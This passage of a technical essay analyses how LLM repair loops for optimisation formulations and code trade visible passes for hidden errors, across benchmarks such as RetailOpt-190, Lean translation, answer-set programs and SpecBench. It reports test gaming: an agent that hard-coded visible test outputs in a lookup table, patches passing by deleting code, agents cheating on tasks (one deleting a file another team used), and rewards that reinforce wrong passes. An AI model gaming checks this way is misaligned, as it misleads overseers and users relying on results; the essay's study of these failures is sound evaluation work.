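| 1 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 65% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 51% |
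| 3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 37% |

The language model fixes most of the coding slips early, so in later rounds it works mainly on the conflicts, where most of its repairs are wrong. The share of correct repairs therefore falls in later rounds, which an average over all rounds would hide.

### When a visible failure is preferable

Whether another round is worth running depends on what a wrong plan costs. Let G be the gain from a correct formulation and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with a visible failure. Another round pays, leaving aside the cost of computing, if:

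```
a × G  >  b × L
```

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the loop is worthwhile only if L is less than a quarter of G. If both equal one unit, the first drafts are worth 45 – 15 = 30 units per 100 problems, and five rounds of repair reduce this to 52.75 – 46 = 6.75. The user would do better to give the 40 visible failures to a human modeller. G is also smaller than it may seem, because a correct automatic repair saves only the time a modeller would need to fix the draft. That might be an hour, whereas a wrong schedule could disrupt a factory for a week.

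If a and b stay constant, the decision whether to run another round is the same each time, so the loop should run either to the end or not at all. With the mixed drafts above and L equal to G, it should stop after the second round, because the third would add 1.6 correct formulations and 2.6 wrong ones.

Stroebl and colleagues found such early stopping points in ordinary programming tasks. They drew 200 programs per task from several models and accepted the first that passed a standard set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the program was correct. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though the attempts themselves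 carried no penalty. For some weak models, it was zero if a wrong program lost more points than a correct one gained. Stroebl and colleagues explain that tasks requiring many attempts tend to be harder and therefore produce more wrong programs that pass. This reason for stopping early also applies to optimisation, but the rates do not, because the attempts were independent programs rather than repairs.

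### Correct formulations can become wrong

In the model above, the number of correct formulations can never fall, because the loop does not touch a draft that has passed. Some systems do keep revising drafts that run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe that case. They use two probabilities: CL, that a correct answer stays correct when the model revises it, and CS, that a wrong answer becomes correct. Accuracy then moves from its initial value towards a limit:

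```
accuracy after t rounds  =  U – (CL – CS)^t × (U – initial accuracy)
where  U  =  CS / (1 – CL + CS)
```

The limit U does not depend on the starting accuracy. If the model keeps 95% of its correct answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones in each round, accuracy tends to 80%, so a system that started at 60% would improve and one that started at 90% would get worse. Yang and colleagues estimated the two probabilities from a single round and found that the predicted curve closely matched five rounds of real revisions across eight models and eight datasets. Their tests covered mathematics, programming and general questions, and the models answered the same question again without feedback from a solver.

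Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, collected 18,204 outputs from six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on 3,034 optimisation problems, then applied several repair systems. Before repair, 4,931 of the outputs had the correct answer. Opt-Verifier, which has a language model judge both the formulation and the solution, raised that total to 7,070, but it made 511 of the originally correct answers wrong. ReLoop raised the total only to 5,760 but lost none of the originally correct answers.

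A loop that revises only failing drafts can still cause regressions, which count towards b in the a/b model. For example, a correct formulation may crash because of a misspelt variable name and be sent for repair. If the repair fixes the name but also drops a constraint, the model then passes its checks with an incorrect formulation.

### RetailOpt-190 and the feasibility–correctness gap

To measure marginal correctness, researchers need to know how many programs run and how many are correct, with and without the repair step. Lian and colleagues report these figures for ReLoop. RetailOpt-190, their own set of 190 retail inventory problems, is the harder of the two benchmarks in this comparison.

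The base case has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods, and one product can replace another that runs out. The 38 scenarios are variations on this case, made for example by cutting storage to 30% or requiring orders of at least 300 units. Each scenario has five numerical versions that differ only in demand and storage, which vary by up to 15%, so a misreading of one version will probably recur in the other four. Under the strict standard, a formulation counts as correct if its objective value is within 0.01% of the reference, with a looser tolerance for problems with whole-number orders.

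Many typical mistakes in these problems do not cause an error message. For instance, if the formulation doesn't state that the retailer starts with no stock, the solution can include sales of goods the retailer never bought, and the total cost drops to almost nothing. Another common mistake is to reverse which product can replace which. In pilot tests, four leading language models made this mistake about 35% of the time.

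One group of 20 problems tests the limits of feasibility, with demand far above what the retailer can supply or almost no storage. The correct formulation remains feasible because it allows the retailer to lose sales and pay a penalty. A draft that requires the retailer to meet all demand is infeasible, and the right repair is to allow lost sales. None of the five models that Lian and colleagues tested solved any of these 20 problems correctly, with or without ReLoop. With the full ReLoop system, every program by Claude Opus 4.6 returned a feasible plan, so all 20 of its plans for these problems were silent failures.

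Lian and colleagues call the difference between the execution rate and the share of correct formulations the feasibility–correctness gap. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with a direct prompt, the gap was almost 91 percentage points. A more structured prompt, which asks the model to understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and check it, reduced the gap to about 50 points, mostly because the execution rate fell from 91.1% to 53.2%. The repair step then raised the execution rate to 97.4%, and the gap widened to almost 92 points.

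### ReLoop's repair step in counts

The repair step lets the language model rewrite a failing program up to three times. The table compares results from the structured prompt alone with results after the repair step is added, both without ReLoop's perturbation tests. The second benchmark, MAMO-ComplexLP, contains 203 shorter problems whose constraints interact less. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

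| Benchmark and model | Programs that run | Correct | Additional passes | Additional correct | Correct among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190, Claude Opus 4.6 | 178 → 189 | 59 → 59 | 11 | 0 | 33.1% → 31.2% |
| RetailOpt-190, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 101 → 185 | 7 → 11 | 84 | 4 | 6.9% → 5.9% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP, Claude Opus 4.6 | 194 → 199 | 150 → 153 | 5 | 3 | 77.3% → 76.9% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 178 → 180 | 121 → 123 | 2 | 2 | 68.0% → 68.3% |

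On RetailOpt-190, the repair step raised Claude's execution rate from 93.7% to 99.5%, while its accuracy stayed at 31.1%. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, an increase of more than half, but the step also added 80 silent failures. Marginal correctness was 4 out of 84, or just under 5%. By the rule above, the repair step was worth running for DeepSeek only if the harm from a wrong plan is less than one twentieth of the benefit from a correct one.

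Some of the repaired formulations were nearly right. If an objective value within 1% of the reference counts as correct, the repair step added nine correct formulations for DeepSeek instead of four, and one for Claude instead of none. Even then, about nine in ten of the additional passes were wrong.

The results for MAMO-ComplexLP are much better. Five of the seven additional passes were correct, about the same rate as among the programs that ran on the first attempt. Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* puts this benchmark in its lowest category for reference-answer quality, with at least 20% of the answers wrong. The same paper rates RetailOpt-190 as hand-verified. A wrong reference answer usually makes a correct repair look incorrect, so the real rate on MAMO-ComplexLP may be higher.

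These figures are net changes. If the second run gained six correct formulations and lost two, the table would show a gain of four. Losses should be rare here because the repair step leaves working programs alone, but Lian and colleagues do not report gains and losses separately for this step. They do for some other steps, and those net changes include losses. On RetailOpt-190, for example, the structured prompt corrected 20 of Claude's formulations but made four correct ones incorrect.

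The meaning of "runs" is also unclear. In the main text, it covers programs for which the solver returns a feasible plan, but in one appendix it covers all programs without a runtime error, which would include infeasible ones. Under the appendix's definition, some of the 84 additional DeepSeek programs may not have produced a plan.

The ORSMT experiments tested ReLoop on far more problems, though with weaker models. ReLoop added 829 correct answers, 631 of them from the two smallest models. Failure rates do not fully explain this, because a mid-sized model with 14 billion parameters failed to produce a working program more often than the smallest model but gained only 52 correct answers, while the smallest gained 227. In another part of the study, the mid-sized model did all the revising. If it also did so here, some of the gain came from a stronger model rewriting a weaker one's work. Zhang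 and colleagues do not report how many additional programs ran, so marginal correctness cannot be calculated.

A stricter reported measure requires both a correct answer and code that matches the mathematical formulation the model had written down. ReLoop added only 156 outputs that meet it. The other new answers are not necessarily wrong, since a repair may have corrected the code and left a mistaken written formulation unchanged.

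### Errors that the solver exposes and errors that it does not

The loop cannot fix a silent failure in the first draft, because the solver reports nothing to fix. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens if a language model reviews its earlier attempt and tries again anyway, using IndustryOR, a benchmark of problems from industry. Three rounds of this reflection fixed 66.7% of the errors where the program crashed or the solver reported that the formulation was infeasible, and 21.4% of those where the program returned a value but the formulation did not match the text.

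The difference is large, but Zhou and colleagues give no counts. The 21.4% could be three out of 14, and the 66.7% could be two out of three or four out of six, so both may be based on only a handful of problems.

The meaning of "fixed" for the first group is also unclear. If it means that the formulation became correct, marginal correctness was at least 66.7%, because the number of additional passes cannot exceed the number of failing drafts. That would be far better than on RetailOpt-190. But in a table elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues divide failing programs into only two groups, those "correctly repaired" and those that still produce an error. The table has no group for programs that run but are wrong, so "correctly repaired" can mean only that the program ran. If the 66.7% uses the same definition, it is a pass rate.

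That table, which covers the programs tried during SemOPT's search, does show roughly how quickly failing programs start to pass. After three rounds, 35.9% still failed on IndustryOR, 25.3% on ComplexLP and 18.2% on ComplexOR. In the a/b model, a + b is therefore about 0.29, 0.37 and 0.43 per round, lower than the 0.5 in the example.

The accuracy scores are easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare reflection against a single prompt on seven benchmarks. They do not state how many problems each benchmark contains, but the percentages for the three harder ones are consistent with 42, 111 and 18 problems.

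| Benchmark | Single prompt | With reflection | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 65.4% | 65.0% | – |
| NL4LP | 75.8% | 76.4% | – |
| EasyLP | 87.2% | 87.2% | – |
| ReSocratic | 67.5% | 68.0% | – |
| IndustryOR | 47.6% | 54.8% | 20 → 23 of 42 |
| ComplexLP | 41.4% | 39.6% | 46 → 44 of 111 |
| ComplexOR | 44.4% | 38.9% | 8 → 7 of 18 |

Reflection raised the IndustryOR score by 7 points, but that is only three problems. It made no difference on EasyLP, changed three other scores by less than one point each, and lowered the scores on ComplexLP and ComplexOR. The 5.5-point drop on ComplexOR is a single problem. The model also sampled its answers with considerable randomness, so two runs with the same prompt could differ by this much. The scores show no clear effect of reflection on correctness, and the IndustryOR experiment used the one benchmark where reflection seemed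 to help.

Many more rounds of repair may correct more formulations. Zhou and colleagues selected 79 problems for which three direct attempts had all been wrong. After 25 rounds of criticising and revising its own answers, the model had solved 44 of them (55.7%). Fresh attempts would probably have solved some of these too, since three wrong attempts can be bad luck. SemOPT's search, guided by a model trained to judge correctness, solved 53 of the 79 with about the same number of calls.

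Most silent errors never enter a solver-driven repair loop. Zhang and colleagues' ORSMT study found 1,905 outputs whose code provably described a different problem from the written formulation. ReLoop's execution check failed to flag 1,716 of them. As expected of a feasibility check, it flagged only 2% of the programs that allowed plans the formulation ruled out, compared with 14% of those that ruled out plans the formulation allowed.

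### Bad repairs or bad drafts

Low marginal correctness does not prove that the repairs did any damage. Suppose a draft for RetailOpt-190 crashes because it refers to period 21 when there are only 20 periods, and it also reverses which product can replace which. If the language model fixes only the period, the program runs but gives a wrong answer because of an error that was already in the draft. If the language model instead fixes the crash in an otherwise correct draft by deleting a storage limit, the repair itself introduces the error. In both cases, one more program passes and the number of correct formulations stays the same.

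The two causes can be written separately. Among the failing drafts that eventually pass, let q be the share that were correct apart from the fault that stopped them. Let r be the probability that the loop removes such a fault without causing another error. Let u be the probability that it also corrects all the other errors in a draft that had more than one. Then:

```
marginal correctness  =  q × r  +  (1 – q) × u
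```

If u is close to zero, DeepSeek's rate of just under 5% could mean that 5% of the drafts were otherwise correct and the loop repaired nearly all of them properly. It could also mean that half were otherwise correct and the loop spoiled nine out of ten of those. The developer needs better first drafts in the first case and safer repairs in the second.

The first explanation fits the DeepSeek results well. Only 6.9% of the programs that ran without repair were correct. At that rate, about six of the 84 repaired programs would be correct; four were, and chance easily explains the difference. Lian and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to invalid code caused by the structured prompt. Many of the drafts therefore probably had no conflict that the model could resolve by dropping a constraint.

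Claude's result is harder to explain in this way. A third of its programs that ran on the first attempt were correct. At that rate, three or four of the 11 repaired programs would have been correct, but none was. The probability of this would be about 1% if the 11 cases were independent and no harder than the rest, but both assumptions are probably false. Versions of the same scenario tend to fail together, and Claude solved none of the 60 problems in three of the benchmark's eight groups, even with the full system. If most of the 11 cases came from those groups, the repairs were unlikely to produce correct programs.

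The repair itself may also damage the formulation. ReLoop prompts the language model to "generate completely new code that avoids the error", and complete rewrites often changed the intended problem in ORLoopBench. Every draft there was a correct formulation with a planted error, so q was close to 1 and the results measured r almost directly. Researchers could test which explanation holds for ordinary drafts by correcting by hand only the fault that the solver reported, checking whether the rest of the formulation was right, and comparing the result with the language model's repair of the same draft.

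## What similar loops do in proof assistants, logic programs and software

Few optimisation studies report how a repair loop affects both correctness and the execution rate. Researchers in other fields have more evidence, because they have compared results with and without similar loops or scored the output on tests that the language model never saw. How far each result applies to optimisation depends partly on how much of the user's request the loop's check covers. A compiler, like a solver, does not check the output against the request at all, whereas a set of tests covers part of it.

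### Translating mathematics into Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone first has to write the theorem in Lean's language. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this for 227 statements from university textbooks. The models translated only the statement and left a placeholder for the proof. If Lean compiles the result, every symbol in it exists and the parts fit together, but the statement can still differ from the textbook's, for example because the model left out a condition.

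The textbooks contain no Lean code to compare with, so the researchers used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges. A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the text. In a blind audit of 59 translations by another system, this criterion matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections, so the criterion was sometimes too strict with good translations.

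In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 translated all 227 statements eight times, once for each combination of three tools. One tool supplied a first draft from a specialised translation model. Another searched the web and looked up definitions in Lean's mathematical library. The third, the feedback tool, compiled the code and returned the error messages. With feedback, a run ended when the code compiled or after 24 steps. The prompt also included an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but nothing enforced it. The stopping rule therefore resembled that of a solver-driven repair loop.

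The table shows the effect of adding feedback to each combination of the other two tools. Most of the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Other tools | Compile | Faithful | Additional passes | Additional faithful | Marginal correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 → 203 | 45 → 127 | 149 | 82 | 55% |
| Draft | 65 → 207 | 56 → 122 | 142 | 66 | 46% |
| Search | 109 → 189 | 80 → 132 | 80 | 52 | 65% |
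| Draft and search | 121 → 198 | 84 → 131 | 77 | 47 | 61% |

Feedback alone nearly tripled the number of faithful statements. Its marginal correctness, the share of additional passes that are correct, was 55%, compared with just under 5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on RetailOpt-190. But the judges rejected 67 of the 149 additional passes, and the share of compiled statements that were faithful fell from 83% to 63%. Under the rule from the previous section, the loop is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong statement is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a correct one.

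The true figure is probably a little higher than 55%, because the judges were too strict. Human reviewers checked all 67 compiled statements that the criterion rejected for the version with all three tools, and judged 13 of them faithful. A separate expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted statements. If the same error rates applied to the version with feedback alone, its marginal correctness would be about 61%.

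One of the rejected translations concerns logarithms of complex functions. According to the textbook, a function g on a region has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it turns every closed loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version of the loop condition doesn't use the loop that g produces. It requires only that some loop with the right property exist, and a loop that stays at one point always qualifies. The condition therefore holds for every function, so the Lean statement implies that any function without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without its origin. As with the slack variable in the bakery's cake rule, the condition is still in the code but no longer excludes anything. The example does not show whether the error was in the first draft or was introduced during a repair.

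Zhang and colleagues also counted gains and losses separately. Adding only feedback made 90 statements faithful, but 8 of the 45 that were originally faithful no longer were. These were separate runs, so a loss could come from a worse first draft or a bad repair.

Long runs ended in a faithful statement much less often. With feedback, the rate fell from 82.9% for runs of one or two steps to 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. Without feedback, it fell from 34.5% to 18.9%. Difficult statements take more steps, and the longest runs include those that never compiled, so the fall does not prove that extra rounds made the translations worse. A high number of rounds is still a useful warning, and an optimisation system can easily count them.

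Search had a different effect from feedback. When the model already had feedback, adding search reduced the number of statements that compiled from 203 to 189 but slightly raised the number of faithful ones, from 127 to 132. Judged by pass rate alone, search would have seemed to make the results worse. A model that can look up what a symbol means has less need to try alternatives until one compiles, and with search the model called the compiler 29% less often.

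### Adding a check of meaning to the loop

Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a similar comparison on 300 competition problems with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. When the model had a written solution to each problem, compiler feedback raised the share of statements that compiled from 73.0% to 96.0%, and the share that also satisfied an independent judge from 54.3% to 74.3%. Marginal correctness was therefore about 87%, far higher than in the GPT-5.2 experiment. They write that feedback from the compiler alone often makes code compile by dropping or trivialising hypotheses, but at most a small minority of the additional passes here can have gone wrong in that way.

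The loop did worse without the written solutions. In a version that splits the translation into four stages, compiler feedback raised the compile rate from 62.0% to 95.7%, but the share that also satisfied the judge rose only from 29.7% to 42.7%, a marginal correctness of 39%. Part of the difference arises because the judge tended to reject a legitimate way of translating questions that ask for an unknown value. Even so, the comparison suggests that repairs work better when the model has more information about what the statement should say.

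Hirtz and colleagues then added a language model that compares each draft with the text and returns criticism, and the loop continued until the code compiled and this internal check accepted it. With the written solutions available, the share passing the internal check rose from 73.3% to 96.3%, while the share passing the independent judge rose only from 74.3% to 76.3%. The independent judge requires four unanimous votes, so it may have missed some real improvements. But strictness alone does not easily explain a gain of 23 points on one measure and 2 on the other, since the two had differed by only one point before. More likely, repeated revision found drafts that the internal check wrongly accepted. Adding a language-model reviewer to an optimisation system's loop is likely to have the same effect, so measuring the result would require a separate check.

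### When the judge makes more mistakes than the translator

Newer models need the loop much less. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt and no tools. Lean compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations, compared with 87.2% for GPT-5.2 with all three tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each newer model's translations. The gaps of 11 and 13 points between compilation and acceptance look like silent failures.

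Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 rejected translations and found errors in four. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or both of these. The review missed about one in six errors on translations with human labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. However, Lean also proved the equivalence of nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, and that result does not depend on any reviewer.

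A short formula explains why this happens. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, f the share of good translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then:

```
share of rejections that are real errors  =  e(1 – m) / (e(1 – m) + (1 – e)f)
```

If the judge's f and m are both 10%, 79% of the translations it rejects are actually wrong when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% are wrong.

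The formula applies to any check of optimisation formulations, including a benchmark whose reference values are sometimes wrong. As models improve, a larger share of the apparent silent failures will be mistakes in the check. Results from GPT-5.2 or older models are therefore a poor guide to how many silent failures a current model produces. They are more useful for comparing versions of a loop, because the same judge scores every version.

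### Answer-set programs

Answer-set programming resembles optimisation more closely. A programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver either finds a solution that meets them all, called an answer set, or reports that none exists. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five language models write such programs for logic puzzles, sudoku variants, planning problems and reasoning with exceptions. Revising the programs raised the models' average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%.

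The researchers also sorted the wrong final programs for the puzzles and sudokus by type. The counts combine four models and leave out DeepSeek V3, the weakest.

| Final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Time limit reached | 17 | 9 |
| No answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |
| All wrong programs | 610 | 258 |

A wrong answer set corresponds to a silent failure. If both columns cover the same number of programs, revision produced 352 more correct programs and ten more silent failures, a marginal correctness of about 97%. These are net changes, but the loop clearly did not reach a solution mainly by dropping constraints, because that would have sharply reduced the number of programs without an answer set and increased the number with a wrong one.

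Two features of the experiment help to explain the good result. First, the initial drafts failed mostly because of syntax, which the models knew poorly, and many were probably sound otherwise. Second, after the solver found an answer set, the language model saw the solution and decided whether to accept it or revise the program. With a logic puzzle, the model can compare a filled grid with a short list of clues. A delivery plan with thousands of numbers is much harder to check by reading, and it can satisfy every stated rule without being the best plan.

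The reliability of the decision to accept a solution also varied with the model making it. Across all the problems, 5.1% of the solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong (50 of 989). The rate was 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.4% for o4-mini, 13.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 37.3% for DeepSeek V3 (249 of 667).

Revision made some results worse. On a task that asks whether a conclusion holds in at least one answer set, DeepSeek V3 scored 71.0% without revision and 55.3% with it, after an average of more than four rounds per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8%. Both models had done well by their own standards on the first attempt, so there were more correct programs that revision could break.

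### Tax forms and independent test cases

Unlike the loop in *Beyond Compilation*, the one in *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) had examples of the right answer. Language models turned US tax forms and instructions into programs. The loop ran these programs on worked tax returns and compared every cell of the form with the known value. The researchers then scored the programs on other returns, which accountants had written independently and the models had never seen.

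They compared ordinary debugging, in which the model could revise the whole program, with cell-by-cell repair, in which it rewrote only the functions whose cells had the wrong value. The table gives the share of unseen returns on which every cell was correct.

| Tax year and model | First draft | Ordinary debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95.0% |
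| 2025, Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 2025, GPT-6 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2024, GPT-5.5 | 29.4% | 72.5% | 35.3% |
| 2024, Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| 2024, GPT-6 | 100.0% | 86.3% | 100.0% |

Most of the gains are large, and they carried over to returns that the repair had not used. This is strong evidence that a loop can produce correct code when its check contains enough of the right answers.

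In the 2024 results, however, ordinary debugging made the two strongest models' first drafts worse. GPT-6's draft was correct on all 51 returns before debugging and on 44 afterwards, while Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 47 to 39. Cell-by-cell repair left both scores unchanged. The number of separate mistakes may be small, because one wrong cell can make many returns wrong. GPT-5.5, for instance, got the refund line wrong, which affected every return with a refund.

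Optimisation users rarely have anything like the worked tax returns. A company would need the correct plan, or at least the correct optimal value, for several versions of its own problem. The tax results are encouraging for companies whose past data can supply these.

Worked examples also leave parts of a program untested. The repair returns for 2024 exercised 94.6% of the cells but only 44.0% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take, for example for married and single taxpayers. The unseen returns covered 73.1% of the branches, so a program could score 100% and still be wrong for some taxpayers. Han and colleagues randomly sampled 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5. For each cell, they used an AI coding tool to look for either a proof that it matched a reference program or an input on which the two differed. The tool proved 43 equivalent. Of the other seven cases, six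 were due to a mistake by the model and one to a mistake in the reference.

### Patches that passed by deleting code

Automatic software repair predates language models. In the early 2010s, GenProg, RSRepair and AE tried many small edits to a faulty program and accepted any edit that made the program pass its tests. Their developers reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects, RSRepair 24 of 24, and AE 54 of 105.

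*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reports correct patches for only 2, 2 and 3 of these defects. Many of the other patches did not produce the right output on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only for exit code 0, which usually means that the program finished without an error. A solver's "optimal" status is a similarly weak sign that a model is correct.

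Most of the patches that did produce the right output on every test input had the same effect as a single deletion. This was true of 104 of 110 patches by GenProg, 37 of 44 by RSRepair and 22 of 27 by AE, or 90% overall. The tests often barely covered what the deleted code did, and some deletions opened security holes. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects, at least as many as each of the other systems. When they reran GenProg on the defects it had repaired wrongly, using corrected and additional tests, it produced no patches.

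Deleting a piece of code is an easy way to pass when that code causes the failure and no test covers what it was for. Removing a constraint from an infeasible optimisation formulation works in the same way. The 90% figure does not carry over, because it comes from systems that searched through edits without using any description of what the program should do. A language model has the written problem and can often use it to identify why a constraint is there. The answer-set results suggest how much difference such a description can make.

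### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents that write whole software systems have a similar problem. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature, and revises its code over many steps. Hidden tests then combine those features without adding any requirement to the specification. In a database task, for example, the visible tests join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test does both in one query.

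The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

```
gap  =  share of visible tests passed  –  share of hidden tests passed
```

The agents passed almost all the visible tests with every model, so passing them was weak evidence of quality. The gap varied widely and grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the value that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero.

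Optimisation formulations are much shorter than these programs, so the slope does not apply to them directly, but they can have the same underlying problem. A formulation in RetailOpt-190, for example, can handle storage, shelf life and substitution separately without connecting them properly.

An even closer parallel is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it on more than 900 valid C programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Tests that contain only valid programs can detect a compiler that rejects too much but not one that accepts too much, just as a feasibility check cannot detect missing constraints.

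More steps did not reliably close the gap. The average gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. Zhao and colleagues had found a clearer trend in an earlier experiment, in which agents tried to speed up short programs for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each program ran on its own, and the researchers measured separately whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

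This comparison covers the same tasks at both points, so unlike the results for long runs in Lean, it is not distorted by difficult tasks taking longer. It is therefore better evidence that repetition itself can widen a gap. But those agents kept trying to improve a score, while most repair loops in optimisation stop the first time the solver returns "optimal". The finding applies more directly to a system that keeps revising the model to get a better objective value. Such a system would favour leaving out constraints, because removing a constraint never makes the optimum worse.

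### Drift and deliberate cheating

Two SpecBench programs show that similar scores can have different causes. One agent wrote a database with separate code for each feature and no shared record of the tables and columns in use. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Another agent, working on a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up answers in the table instead of compiling, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower.

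The database is an example of drift. The agent tried to build what the specification described, but the code went wrong in ways the tests did not detect. The lookup table is deliberate exploitation, since the agent was trying to pass the tests instead of doing the task. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and drift was much more common.

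The patches from the 2010s cannot have been deliberate, because a random search through edits has no intentions. They show that a weak check is enough to favour deletion. The Lean, answer-set and tax experiments measured results but not the cause of each error. Their figures, like ReLoop's silent failures, may include some exploitation, but ordinary mistakes can account for all of them.

Other tests measure cheating directly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space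 in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The rates differ widely between current models. Gray Swan reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

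For someone choosing a model to repair formulations, these figures help assess the risk that the model will knowingly delete a constraint to get an "optimal" status. That risk now appears small with the best models, at least on ordinary tasks, but would be a serious concern with the worst. The figures put no upper limit on drift, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs can still misread a rule far more often.

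The two problems also need different remedies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that when 22 models were instructed not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording. Such an instruction can help only if the model recognises that it is cheating, so it does not help a model that has read "exactly one" as "at most one" and believes that its repaired formulation is correct.

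## Training models on the solver's verdict

A repair loop uses the solver's verdict to decide when to stop revising a draft, but it doesn't change the language model. Reinforcement learning uses the verdict to adjust the language model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that it produces rewarded answers more often on later problems. Training therefore changes the probabilities of a correct pass and a wrong pass, which stay fixed in the a/b model of repeated repair. As a result, a flaw in the check can affect the language model's first drafts, even for users who never run a repair loop.

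### How a reward changes the model

In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward, and the training procedure compares it with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward – group mean) / group standard deviation
```

The procedure then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

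Suppose a group of eight drafts contains two correct formulations, three silent failures and three infeasible models. If the reward is 1 for an "optimal" status and 0 for anything else, the five passing drafts each have an advantage of +0.77 and the infeasible ones have –1.29. Training then reinforces the silent failures as strongly as the correct formulations. If the reward is 1 only for the right objective value, the two correct drafts each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have –0.58.

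The status reward also provides no training signal once all eight drafts pass, because every advantage is then zero, even if all eight formulations are wrong.

### Paying for status, value or diagnosis

The bakery example shows how these rewards apply to different repairs. Its draft was infeasible because the language model had swapped the two variables in the rule that limits cakes to half the number of loaves.

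| Final formulation | Status reward | Value reward if a cake earns 5 | Value reward if a cake earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake rule corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cake rule deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loaf minimum deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oven hours raised to 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Still infeasible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value reward is much more selective, but it requires a reference answer for every training problem. It also rewards deleting a constraint that doesn't affect the best plan, as in the last column.

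A third kind of reward credits the model for correctly naming the constraints that cause the conflict. By itself, this reward is the same whether the model then corrects the cake rule or deletes the loaf minimum.

### The reward in ORLoopBench

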